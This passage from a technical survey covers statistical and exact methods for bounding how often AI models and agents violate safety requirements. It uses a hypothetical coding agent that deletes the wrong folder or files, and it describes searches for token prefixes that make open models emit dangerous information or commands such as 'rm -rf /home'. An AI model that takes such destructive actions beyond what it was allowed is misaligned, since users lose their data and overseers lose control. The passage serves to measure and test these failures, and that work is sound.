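Within this fragment, the probability of failure is 2/3 from s₁, 1/3 from s₂ and 5/12, or about 0.417, from the start.

The three fractions also serve as a certificate, a short proof that a reader can check without solving equations. The failure state has the value 1, and every state outside the fragment has the value 0. The reader checks that the value at each state is no greater than the probability-weighted average of the values at its next states. For s₀, that average is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 5/12. If the check succeeds everywhere, the value at the start is a lower bound on the failure probability.

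When the system has open choices, the check can accept a wrong value. *High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two states. If the scheduler sends the run back and forth between them forever, the run never fails, yet the check accepts any value that the two states share. The paper's certificate therefore includes a second set of numbers, which must rise along some route out of every such loop.

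Open choices also affect the size of the fragment. The scheduler that makes failure most likely doesn't always allow the smallest subsystem, so the search has to choose the scheduler and the states together. In the previous section's example, with options α and β and a limit of 0.75, the smallest subsystem has three states: the choice, the state that follows α, and failure. This fragment replaces a list of three paths and a rule that switched between the options.

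### Pointing to lines of the program

Engineers usually describe a model in a short program, and a tool generates the states. In the language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, each command has a condition and a list of possible updates with their probabilities. Wimmer and colleagues look for the smallest set of commands that breaks the limit on its own. Any repair has to change at least one command in this set, because changing only the others leaves the violation in place.

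They tested the idea on a protocol in which processes reach a joint decision by flipping coins. Each flip moves a shared counter up or down, and the decision depends on which end the counter reaches first. They planted a bug by making the coin land on 0 with probability 0.8, which raised the maximum probability that all processes finish with 0 from 0.5556 to 0.9999. For a limit of 0.5, the smallest set of commands that still exceeded it left out the one that moves the counter up. They took this as a hint that the coin flip was at fault. It is only a hint, because the protocol with a fair coin also exceeds 0.5.

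How much this helps depends on the model. In a model of the protocol that FireWire devices use to elect a leader, 28 of the 68 commands were enough to violate the requirement. Those commands are much easier to inspect than the smallest critical subsystem found for the largest version of the model, which has 412 of the 33,425 states. In a model of a network protocol for sharing a channel, however, the smallest set contained 32 of the 34 commands, so an engineer would learn very little from it.

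### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

Deciding whether a command set of a given size exists is NP-complete, and so is the corresponding question for critical subsystems when the model has open choices. Wimmer and colleagues, like Chadha and Viswanathan, prove hardness by reduction from the problem of covering a set with triples.

Suppose a run begins by picking one of the numbers 1 to 6 at random. It then moves to any available triple that contains that number, and from there it always fails. The triples are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, and the requirement is that the failure probability is below 1. A fragment of this system refutes the requirement only if every number still has a triple to move to. {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} cover all six numbers, so the fragment can leave out {3, 4, 5}. The smallest fragment is easy to find here, but in general, finding the fewest triples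 that cover every number is a well-known NP-complete problem, and a fast way to find the smallest fragment would also solve that problem.

Researchers search for the smallest explanation with a mixed integer linear programming solver, which optimises a sum subject to inequalities when some variables must be whole numbers. Each state or command gets a variable that is 1 if the explanation includes it and 0 if not. Further variables hold the failure probabilities, and the inequalities force the failure probability at the start above θ. The solver minimises the number of included items minus half the failure probability at the start. Subtracting this half breaks ties in favour of the more probable fragment, but is never enough to offset an extra item.

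Solvers often find the smallest counterexample in seconds, then spend a long time proving that nothing smaller exists. Wimmer and colleagues stopped each attempt after ten minutes and found a set of 28 commands for each of the four versions of the FireWire model, but could prove it was minimal for only three. A reader doesn't need that proof, since a counterexample with 29 commands would refute the requirement just as well. Faster methods that build a fragment from probable paths don't guarantee a minimum, but Ábrahám and colleagues report that in some cases the fragments were only about 10% larger than the minimum.

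### Grouping failing transcripts

Transcripts of a language-model agent are even harder to read than lists of paths. Two long transcripts almost never match word for word, so every failing run is a separate path, and there is no small program whose commands could summarise the runs. People can still group them by the decision that made them fail.

Suppose the coding agent fails in 20 of 1,000 runs. In 13 of them (1.3% of all runs) it redefined the variable that holds the home directory's location, in five (0.5%) it couldn't find what it was meant to delete and chose something else, and in two (0.2%) it misread a path. Someone who reads one transcript of each kind of failure learns most of what the 20 contain.

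The shares add up to 2% only if each run belongs to a single group, so a run with two mistakes needs a rule that assigns it to one group. The shares are also estimates. The largest group makes up more than 1% of this sample, but deciding whether its true rate is also above 1% requires a statistical test. Preventing that mistake would not necessarily bring the overall rate down to 0.7%, because the 13 runs would continue past the point where they went wrong, and some might fail later for another reason.

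Ábrahám and colleagues describe a method by Leitner-Fischer and Leue that turns a model checker's long list of failing paths into a fault tree, a diagram with the failure at the root and one branch for each cause. Each branch shows the events involved, their order if it matters, and the combined probability of its paths. To do the same for transcripts, someone first has to work out what caused the failure in each run.

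### Finding the decisive step

The natural test for whether a step caused a failure is whether the run would still have failed without it, but this gives the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same failure. Suppose an agent deletes a folder, and a clean-up script it started earlier would have deleted the same folder a minute later. Without the agent's command, the folder would still be gone, so the test wrongly rules out that command as the cause.

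Ábrahám and colleagues describe a refinement by Halpern and Pearl that allows a side condition. In this case, the command would have made the difference if the script hadn't been running. Chockler and Halpern assign less responsibility to a step that needs such a condition. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of the smallest side condition it needs, so the command has a responsibility of 1/2. Debbi and Bourahla apply this to counterexamples by multiplying the responsibility of each possible cause by the total probability of the listed paths that pass through its state. They show the user the causes with the highest scores first.

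For an agent that samples its actions, whether a run "would have failed" is a matter of probability. A run might have a 2% chance of failure at the start, 60% after the agent redefines the home-directory variable and 100% after the delete command. The redefinition is then the more useful place to intervene, even though the deletion breaks the rule. In a known Markov chain, these probabilities can be calculated with the same equations as p. For an agent, a tester would have to estimate them by resuming the run many times from each point.

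In most work on agents, a person or a model reads the transcript instead. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. The paper then tests whether language models can identify the same agent and step when they read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly halve the part to be searched. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step.

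The models in that study are now old, so the figures provide little evidence about what current models can do. Exact agreement is also a stricter test than grouping requires. A model that picks the step after the decisive one may still identify the home-directory variable as the cause of the failure and put the run in the right group. A wrong grouping can lead an engineer to make the wrong repair, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the agent fails too often, because the number of failing runs stays the same.

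## Exact lower bounds from a language model's token probabilities

If a tester can read the probability that a language model gave to each token in an answer, they can multiply these probabilities to find how likely the whole answer was. Running the model once over a finished transcript gives all the token probabilities.

The probability of any one answer of ordinary length is tiny. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens with an average surprise of 0.5 nats, where a token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. Such text is fairly predictable, since 0.5 nats corresponds to a probability of 61%, but the whole answer still has a probability of only e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. If every failing answer were that improbable, a counterexample to a 1% limit would need to contain more than 10¹⁰⁶ of them.

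The list gets much shorter if each path stops where the failure occurs. An answer that fails at its tenth token has failed whatever the other 490 tokens are. At the same average surprise, this ten-token beginning, or *prefix*, has a probability of e⁻⁵ (about 0.7%). This figure covers every way of continuing, because the probabilities of the continuations add up to 1. Two such prefixes would together exceed a 1% limit.

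*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) gives a toy example in which a model writes a shell command in response to a request to list files. The judge fails any answer that contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the location of the password file. The most likely failing answer, `rm -rf /home`, has a probability of 0.09. The probability that an answer starts with `rm` is higher, at 0.12, and all of those answers fail. Answers that start with `chmod` also fail, and they add 0.05. The first-token probabilities alone therefore show that the violation rate is at least 0.17.

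### A guided search for failing prefixes

In a real model, failing prefixes are longer and harder to find. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for them in the tree of all possible answers to one prompt. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds a token with the probability the model gives it, and each leaf is a complete answer of up to 128 tokens.

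The method assumes that a failing prefix still fails whatever text follows it. This assumption is natural for a coding agent that must not delete files, since no later command changes the fact that it deleted one. For text, whether the assumption holds depends on the judge. It always holds for a judge that checks for forbidden words, but a judge that evaluates the whole answer might fail an alarming first sentence on its own and pass it when the second sentence is included.

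The search goes as follows:

1. Collect 64 failing and 64 harmless example answers from a model without restrictions. Run the tested model on them, average its internal activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations that tends to go with failing answers.
2. Start with the empty answer, and give every unfinished prefix a score. The score is the prefix's probability multiplied by a measure of how closely its activations point in that direction, plus a bonus for short prefixes inside the second factor.
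3. Take the prefix with the highest score and run the model once to get the next-token probabilities.
4. Extend the prefix with each token that the sampling settings allow (the 10 or 20 most likely ones), and show each extension to the judge.
5. If an extension fails, add its probability to the running total and drop that branch. Otherwise, keep it for further search.

After using half the budget, the procedure switches to taking the most promising prefixes and repeatedly extending each with the most likely next token, until the judge reports a failure or the answer reaches 128 tokens.

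The direction found in step 1 isn't guaranteed to point towards failures, but the bound holds either way because the direction only determines where to search. The total can't exceed p, because it adds up probabilities from the model's ordinary output and no counted prefix extends another, so no answer is counted twice. If the direction is useless, the search finds few failing prefixes or none, and the total is low or zero. A larger budget can raise the total but never lower it, whereas an estimate from samples can rise or fall with each new answer.

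The printed pseudocode contains a mistake. In the second half of the search, it never removes a prefix after counting it, so the program could pick the same prefix again, add another token and count the same answers again. If the experiments ran exactly as printed, their totals could be too high by a factor of up to 500, the number of steps in that half. The conclusions below would still hold with an error that large.

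### What a thousand tokens showed

Nazeri and colleagues tested three open models on requests for dangerous information. They gave each method the same budget of about 1,000 generated tokens and compared the search with ordinary sampling, from which they computed 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals ("Testing a requirement with runs sampled on demand"). These are single settings from four of their experiments, each with a different request:

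| Model | Temperature, tokens allowed per step | Interval for p from sampling | Exact lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1.0, top 20 | 0 to 0.284 | 3.05 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8, top 10 | 0 to 0.049 | 5.95 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0, top 10 | 0.024 to 0.207 | 4.18 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0, top 20 | 0.027 to 0.235 | 5.68 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, sampling produced no failing answer. An upper limit of 0.049 on the violation rate corresponds to about 73 answers without a failure. The search found failing prefixes with a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷. If that were the whole violation rate, it would take about 1.7 million sampled answers, on average, to see one failure.

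This refutes the claim that the model never fails on that request. The software allowed only the ten most likely tokens at each step, so the result shows that the model can still fail when all other tokens are excluded. Refuting "never" would mean little if the model could pick any token. In one experiment, the search found a token that is improbable but still in the top ten, and the model fails after picking it.

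These results don't establish whether the system meets a 1% limit. The exact lower bound is more than 10,000 times too low to show a violation, and the sampling interval includes rates on both sides of 1%, so the true rate could be one in a million or one in thirty.

Sampling did better in the last two rows of the table. Failures were common enough to turn up among a few dozen answers, and the lower ends of both intervals are above 1%, while the exact bounds are millions of times too low. Each row is the most extreme of ten settings tried on its request, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. The exact bounds are probably so low because the failing answers differ in wording long before they fail. At 0.5 nats per token, a failing prefix of 60 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹³, so a search that visits a thousand prefixes covers almost none of the total probability of failure.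 Sampling avoids this problem because it counts failing answers whether or not they resemble each other.

### An upper bound from harmless answers

A lower bound can prove a violation but never compliance, for which the tester needs an upper bound on p. At any stage of the search, every possible answer belongs to one of three groups. Some begin with a failing prefix (total probability F), some are complete answers that the judge has passed (C), and the search hasn't settled the rest (U). Since F + C + U = 1, and anywhere from none to all of the unsettled answers might fail,

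F ≤ p ≤ F + U = 1 − C.

In the toy example, the search completes three harmless answers, `ls -la`, `ls` and `echo ~`, with probabilities 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10. Their total is 0.58, so p is at most 0.42, and the lower bound is 0.17. The toy model therefore violates a 10% limit and meets a 50% limit, but it would take more searching to tell whether it meets a 30% limit.

A harmless prefix contributes nothing to C, because the next token could still make it fail. A harmless answer therefore counts only once it is complete, and its probability shrinks with every token, so long answers are again impractical. Wadhwa and colleagues cap answers at 16 tokens in one task and 32 in two others. Their program always extends the most probable unfinished prefix, and they prove that no other order settles everything above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

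The experiments covered five open models, with 300 prompts for each task, and aimed to determine whether the violation rate on each prompt was above 10%. For Gemma-3-12B on a task that invites toxic text, the lower and upper bounds on that rate averaged 0.68 and 0.97. The program proved that 281 prompts were over the limit and one was within it, leaving 18 undecided. A comparison program that sampled answers at random and summed the exact probabilities of the distinct ones proved only 52 prompts to be over the limit, even though it ran the model almost four times as often.

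That comparison makes sampling look worse than it is, because the comparison program had to reach certainty and discarded the information in repeated and improbable answers. It drew at least 67 answers per prompt on average. If most of them fail, an ordinary statistical test can easily show a failure rate above 10%, with a small chance of error.

Prompts for insecure code were harder to settle, with 40% to 54% undecided, depending on the model. For Qwen3-4B, the number of undecided prompts fell as the search went deeper, but each step cost five times as much or more:

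| Settles every prefix with probability above | Undecided coding prompts, of 300 | Runs of the model per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 176 | 219 |
| 10⁻³ | 143 | 1,161 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 99 | 6,126 |

A revised version of the paper also compares the program with the guided search by Nazeri and colleagues, using 50 prompts per task and the same budget for each prompt. On one task, toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, Wadhwa and colleagues used the program to prove that 47 prompts exceeded the 10% limit, while their own implementation of the guided search proved it for 20. This result is weak evidence about how the methods compare at failure rates of one in a million, for which Nazeri and colleagues designed the guidance. When failures are that rare, nearly all of the most probable prefixes are harmless, and a search that follows probability alone may take a long time to reach a failing one.

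### What a truncated tree leaves out

Another approach, used in Gross and colleagues' program LLMChecker, is to build a small Markov chain from the most likely tokens and analyze it with Storm, a probabilistic model checker. At each step, LLMChecker keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches α or their number reaches k, and sends all remaining probability to a dead end. Storm then computes the probability that the text reaches a state with some property, such as a bias towards male terms or a close match with a copyrighted text.

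Even short texts take a lot of computation. For five tokens from Mistral-7B, with α = 0.8 and k = 15, the chain had 255,085 states, and building and checking it took about 13 hours. The computed probability that the text leaned towards male terms was 0.0365. Other runs used texts of two to ten tokens. The probability of continuing the first line of a famous novel with text close to the original was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B.

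Storm's answers are exact for the truncated chain but only lower bounds for the language model. Keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps may leave as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, at the end, and less if the cap on the number of tokens takes effect first. These settings therefore guarantee only that the true figure for Mistral-7B is at least 0.0365, and it could be 0.71 or possibly higher. Gross and colleagues treat a computed probability of zero as verifying that a truncated model shows no bias. That doesn't carry over to the full model, because the discarded tokens may contain the bias.

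In a later paper, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, the same three researchers, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), make the correction explicit. They add the discarded probability back to get an upper bound, and warn that a computed violation probability of zero doesn't prove that violations are impossible. They checked a small model with a vocabulary of 53 tokens that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. After training on 70% of the data, it gave the right plan for every test part, and none of the sequences they kept had the steps in a forbidden order. But they had discarded 2.6% of the probability on average, so the average violation rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2.6%, which doesn't settle whether the model meets a 1% limit. Lowering the cut-off for unlikely tokens from 0.5% to 0.01% still left 1.9% unaccounted for, because the model spreads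 that probability thinly over many alternatives.

Kapoor and colleagues use the same truncation to measure how much probability models give to harmful beginnings, even when their most likely answer is a refusal. Four open models refused all 100 harmful requests in a standard test when the software always took the most likely token. For each model, the researchers then examined trees of eight tokens, with at most two options at each step, and used another language model to label the harmful beginnings. The total probability of these beginnings was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B. Given these labels, the sums are exact for the truncated trees and lower bounds for all possible eight-token beginnings. They are not guaranteed to be lower bounds on the rate of harmful complete answers, because a model can start to comply and then refuse. When Kapoor and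 colleagues sampled complete answers, prompts with higher sums tended to produce more harmful ones, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

### The judge and the sampling settings

The sum is exact, but it can include harmless answers that the judge fails. In most of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues used lists of forbidden words as the judge. Such a judge fails an answer that names a dangerous substance in order to warn against it, or that mentions a hacking tool while explaining a defence. One of the lists even includes ordinary words such as "fire". The bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷ therefore applies to the probability that certain words appear, and the probability of usable instructions could be lower. The same method would work with a better judge, provided that once a prefix fails, every continuation of it also fails. Otherwise, the tester can still judge complete answers, but loses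 the short prefixes that made the calculation feasible.

The bound also depends on the sampling settings, because they change the token probabilities. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. In the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced the bound from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, although some of that drop may have occurred because the search found different prefixes.

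Restricting the model to its top ten tokens changes the system being measured, unlike discarding branches to save time. When software samples from only ten tokens, it scales their probabilities up so that they add to 1, and Nazeri and colleagues compute their bounds for that restricted system. If the ten tokens originally held 95% of the probability at each step, the scaling makes a 50-token prefix 13 times as probable. The bound then doesn't apply to the same model run without the restriction. Gross, Kapoor, Wadhwa and their colleagues leave the kept probabilities unchanged, so their lower bounds hold for the full distribution.

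Testing a model at the settings people will use can make the work easier. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated their test of Qwen3-4B with a temperature of 0.7 and tight limits on unlikely tokens. The number of undecided coding prompts fell from 144 to 9, using about a quarter as many runs, because the model spread its probability over far fewer answers. They also found that repeating the same test changed the verdict on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts. The served model's probabilities vary slightly from run to run, so a bound needs some margin from the threshold.

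### Hidden reasoning and agents

All these methods need the model's next-token probabilities. Developers have them for their own models, and anyone can get them for a model with published weights. Wadhwa and colleagues rule out models that outsiders can reach only through an API.

Models that reason before they answer are also harder to assess, because the reasoning is part of the path and is often much longer than the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts and computed bounds on the answer that follows each chain. With one model, nine of the ten coding prompts were over the 10% limit after some chains and within it after others. The bounds are exact for each chain, but any conclusion about the prompt as a whole rests on a sample of chains.

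For an agent, the tester also has to know how the environment behaves. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) covers the convenient case where someone has written a formal model of the environment with all its probabilities. Adding the language model's choices to that model produces a Markov chain, and the model checker Storm can then compute the failure probability.

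A coding agent works with real files, networks and other people's programs, and nobody knows the probabilities of what they will return. Suppose a network error leads the agent to a fatal command, and the tokens the agent wrote up to and including that command have a combined probability of 0.05, given the error. If the error occurs in a fraction q of runs, the path shows only that p is at least 0.05 × q, which gives no usable bound when q is unknown. If the limit has to hold whatever the network does, a scheduler can choose the error, and 0.05 is enough to refute a 1% limit.

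A sandbox that always returns the same output for the same command would remove the unknown q. But an agent usually writes hundreds or thousands of tokens before it reaches a dangerous command, so even its failing prefixes have probabilities closer to 10⁻¹⁰⁹ than to 0.05.

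## Testing a requirement with runs sampled on demand

When nobody can add up the probabilities of an agent's failing paths, a tester can still run the agent many times and count the failures. The tester only needs a way to start fresh runs and a judge to decide which ones failed, not token probabilities or a model of the network or disk. Younes and Simmons (2002), in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, developed the idea for systems too complicated to solve with equations. Researchers now call it *statistical model checking*. It assumes that every run ends, that the runs are independent and that the violation rate stays the same throughout.

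A failing transcript is weaker evidence than a failing path in a known Markov chain because it doesn't come with a probability. The seven paths that refuted the 1% limit for the three-state agent have known probabilities, so they would refute it no matter how someone had found them. But three failing transcripts might be all the failures in 50 runs or in 50,000, so they give no information about the violation rate until the tester states the number of runs. The clean runs are therefore part of the evidence, even if nobody reads them. A counterexample counts each path once, but if two sampled runs fail in exactly the same way, both count.

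### How many failures are enough

Suppose the tester decides in advance to run the coding agent 100 times. Among agents that meet the 1% limit, one with a failure rate of exactly 1% is the hardest to tell from a violator. The probability that it fails exactly k of the 100 runs is C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail. Adding up the probabilities for each k gives a 7.9% chance of three or more failures and a 1.8% chance of four or more. If the tester accepts a false alarm probability (α) of up to 5%, three failures aren't enough to declare a violation, but four are.

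| Runs, fixed in advance | Failures needed | False alarm probability at p = 1% | Chance of catching an agent with p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 2 | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 4.8% | 85% |

One failure in five planned runs is just enough evidence that an agent exceeds a permitted failure rate of 1%. But small tests rarely detect an agent that fails at twice that rate, and 20 runs detect it even less often than five. One failure in 20 runs is not enough evidence, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has an 18% chance of at least one. The test therefore requires two failures, which are rare even at a 2% failure rate.

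*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) uses a much stricter rule. Its tool, a plug-in for testing Python programs, calculates that 390 runs give a 98% chance of seeing a failure if the failure rate is 1%. If any of those runs fails, the tool reports that the requirement doesn't hold. This limits the chance of missing a violation, but not the chance of a false alarm. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has an 86% chance of failing at least once in 390 runs. The rule makes sense for a program in which any failure is a bug, but not for a requirement that allows some failures.

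### Two hypotheses and a gap between them

No test can limit both the probability of a false alarm and the probability of a miss (β) for every possible agent. Under any rule with a finite number of runs, the probability of declaring a violation changes smoothly with p. If it is at most 5% for an agent at 1%, it can be only slightly higher for an agent at 1.001%, so the test will miss that violation about 95% of the time. Legay and Viswanathan (2009) point out in their tutorial notes, *Simulation + Hypothesis Testing for Solving the Probabilistic Model Checking Problem*, that ideal performance would take infinitely many samples. Even telling a rate of 0.99% from one of 1.01%, with a 5% chance of each error, would take about 2.7 million runs.

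Younes and Simmons therefore give up on the rates closest to the threshold. They choose a margin δ and test two hypotheses, which in terms of the violation rate are:

- H₀, the system complies with room to spare: p ≤ θ − δ
- H₁, the system violates the requirement clearly: p ≥ θ + δ

In the *indifference region* between H₀ and H₁, the tester accepts either verdict. The limit on false alarms applies when H₀ is true, and the limit on misses applies when H₁ is true.

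The number of runs needed depends mainly on the width of this region. In one table by Legay and Viswanathan, narrowing the region from 10 percentage points to half a point raised the number of runs from 55 to 1,056. In another, cutting both error probabilities from one in 100 to one in 10 billion raised it only from 335 to 1,467.

α limits the probability of rejecting a requirement that holds, which is easy to confuse with the probability that a rejected requirement holds. Younes and Simmons first define α correctly, but a page later they write it as the second probability. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a company tests 1,000 agents, of which 100 clearly violate the limit and 900 clearly comply, with α and β both at 5%. The test catches 95 violators and raises 45 false alarms, so about a third of the alarms are false.

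Sampling also requires a way to settle every open choice. The PRISM manual page *Statistical Model Checking* explains that the model checker picks among open choices uniformly at random and displays a warning. If the open choice is which request the user types, the result shows only whether the agent meets the limit on average across requests, weighted by the program's default. It can't show that the agent meets the limit on every input.

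### Wald's sequential test

A plan with a fixed number of runs wastes effort when the outcome becomes clear early. Younes and Simmons use a test by the statistician Abraham Wald that checks the evidence after every run. The test needs one failure rate that counts as complying and one that counts as violating, and the two don't have to be equally far from the limit. For the coding agent with its 1% limit, the complying rate could be 0.5% and the violating rate 2%, with both error probabilities, α and β, set to 5%.

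After each run, the tester computes the likelihood ratio W, which is the probability of the results so far if the rate is 2%, divided by their probability if the rate is 0.5%. With f failures and c clean runs,

W = (0.02/0.005)ᶠ × (0.98/0.995)ᶜ = 4ᶠ × 0.985ᶜ (rounded).

Each failure multiplies W by 4, and each clean run lowers it by about 1.5%. The tester declares a violation when W reaches an upper boundary A, declares compliance when it falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise runs the agent again.

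Wald derives A from the sequences of results that end with the tester declaring a violation. Each is at least A times as probable at a rate of 2% as at 0.5%. The same is true of their sum, so the probability of catching the violator (1 − β) is at least A times the probability of a false alarm (α), which means α ≤ (1 − β)/A. Wald therefore sets A = (1 − β)/α, which is 0.95/0.05 = 19. The same argument for the sequences that end in compliance gives B = β/(1 − α), or 1/19.

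| Failures so far | Declare a violation if the clean runs are at most | Declare compliance once the clean runs reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 194 |
| 1 | never | 286 |
| 2 | never | 377 |
| 3 | 79 | 468 |
| 4 | 171 | 559 |

Three failures with at most 79 clean runs are therefore enough to declare a violation, and 194 clean runs with no failures are enough to declare compliance. Two failures are never enough to declare a violation, even if they are the first two runs, because W is then only 16. Two failures in a row would be surprising at either rate, but the test only measures how much more likely they are at one rate than at the other.

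Younes and Simmons print the two stopping conditions in reverse, so that a high ratio of violating to complying makes the tester accept that the requirement holds. Legay and Viswanathan print them correctly and note that the boundaries don't quite guarantee the chosen error probabilities. The actual probability of a false alarm can be as high as α/(1 − β), which is 5.3% here. In their example, with α = 20% and β = 10%, simulation gave actual error rates of 17.5% and 8.2%.

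The smallest fixed plan with the same two error limits takes 523 runs and declares a violation if six or more fail. For the sequential test, Wald's approximate formula gives an average of 206 runs for an agent that fails 2% of the time and 324 for one that fails 0.5% of the time. The true averages are somewhat higher because the formula ignores how far the last failure carries W past the boundary. A single test can take much longer than average, especially if the agent's failure rate is around 1.1%, where failures and clean runs have roughly offsetting effects on W.

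Because this test uses 0.5% as the complying rate, an agent with a rate of exactly 1% lies in the indifference region, and the test would declare it in violation roughly 40% of the time even though it complies. Three failures among 79 clean runs are therefore evidence that the rate is above 0.5%. Showing that it is above 1% requires testing 1% against 2%. Each failure then only doubles W, so declaring a violation takes at least five failures, and five are enough only if there are no more than 51 clean runs. By Wald's formula, the average test length rises to roughly 680 runs for an agent at 2% and 850 for one at 1%.

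### Intervals for the violation rate

A tester may want an estimate of p as well as a verdict. The method used to compute a 95% confidence interval should capture the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever that rate is. The Clopper–Pearson interval does this by using the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% probability of seeing at least the observed number of failures, and its upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% probability of seeing that number or fewer. Four failures in 100 runs give an interval from 1.1% to 9.9%, which is entirely above the 1% limit.

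If only one direction matters, the tester can put the whole 5% on that side. The lower end of the interval then exceeds 1% at exactly the critical counts given earlier. For one failure in five runs, it is 1.02%, up from 0.5% for the two-sided interval. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses a one-sided bound on how often an agent can be expected to choose a satisfactory tool. Each trial is a series of rounds in which later rounds depend on the agent's earlier choices. Because the series counts as one trial, the test can adapt within it, and the tester can still treat separate trials as independent.

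A simpler bound, which Okamoto proved in 1959, gives the number of runs needed for an estimate within ±ε of the true rate:

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

Okamoto's bound requires ln 40 / 0.0002, or 18,445, runs to estimate a failure rate to within ±1 percentage point at 95% confidence. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision. The difference is larger when failures are rare, because Okamoto's bound ignores the failure rate. With 184 failures in 18,445 runs, it gives an interval from 0% to 2%, which is too wide to be useful for testing a 1% limit. Clopper–Pearson gives an interval from about 0.86% to 1.15% for the same results.

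Budde and colleagues list several common intervals that reach 95% coverage on average over all possible failure rates but not at every rate: the textbook Wald interval and the Wilson, Agresti–Coull, arcsine and logit intervals. Their coverage can fall well below 95% when failures are rare. The Wald interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it shrinks to a single point at zero if no run fails. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of no failures in 100 runs, so the interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

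The Wilson interval is better but still unreliable when the failure rate is near zero. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time meets the 1% limit, but it has a 16% chance of failing at least once in 17 runs. One failure in 17 puts the interval's lower end at 1.05%, which appears to show a violation. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing language-model agents, uses the Wilson interval for its default verdict and Clopper–Pearson for its formal proof. The proof therefore doesn't cover that verdict, and the gap matters most for requirements that allow very few failures.

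Intervals can also be unreliable because of when the tester stops. One popular procedure recomputes the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. But when the failure rate is low, the interval narrows fastest if few runs have failed, so the tester tends to stop when the sample happens to contain too few failures. Budde and colleagues show that under this procedure even Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate less often than their stated confidence level. Of the ten model-checking tools they surveyed that accept a target precision, only two used a sound method by default. The simplest fix is to calculate beforehand how many runs the worst case would need, and then carry out all of them.

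### Stopping when the result looks bad

The critical counts are also valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. Suppose a tester instead checks the results after every run, up to 100, and stops as soon as the failures reach the critical count for the number of runs so far. That happens if there is one failure within the first five runs, two within 35, three within 82 or four within 100. Each condition on its own has a false alarm probability below 5%, but an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% has an 11% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the tester can continue indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

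*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) simulates a registry that admits a new skill for an agent only if a test shows that it improves results. With a single planned test, useless skills got in 4.9% of the time. When the registry repeated a t-test at each new variant, they got in 30% to 35% of the time in all but one set-up. In that set-up, the registry compared new runs with an outdated baseline, and every method in the comparison admitted useless skills at least 65% of the time, including those designed for repeated checks.

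Some statisticians hold that the stopping rule shouldn't matter. In their Bayesian argument, the tester starts with a prior distribution over possible violation rates and updates it after each run, so the updated distribution depends on the results but not on why the tester stopped. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on evaluations of language models, bases its stopping rules on this argument. The argument is correct about belief, but it doesn't limit how often testers accuse compliant agents, and it relies on the prior. A prior that treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives the agent a 99% probability of violating a 1% limit before any runs, and still gives 95% after four clean runs. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports that the stopping rule has no effect on Bayesian tests only when the prior and the hypotheses meet specific conditions.

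### Betting against compliance

*Anytime-valid* tests limit false alarms however often the tester looks and whenever they stop. They work like a series of bets against the claim that the system complies. Start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 2 after every failure and by 0.98/0.99 after every clean run. If the agent's violation rate is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.98/0.99 = 1,

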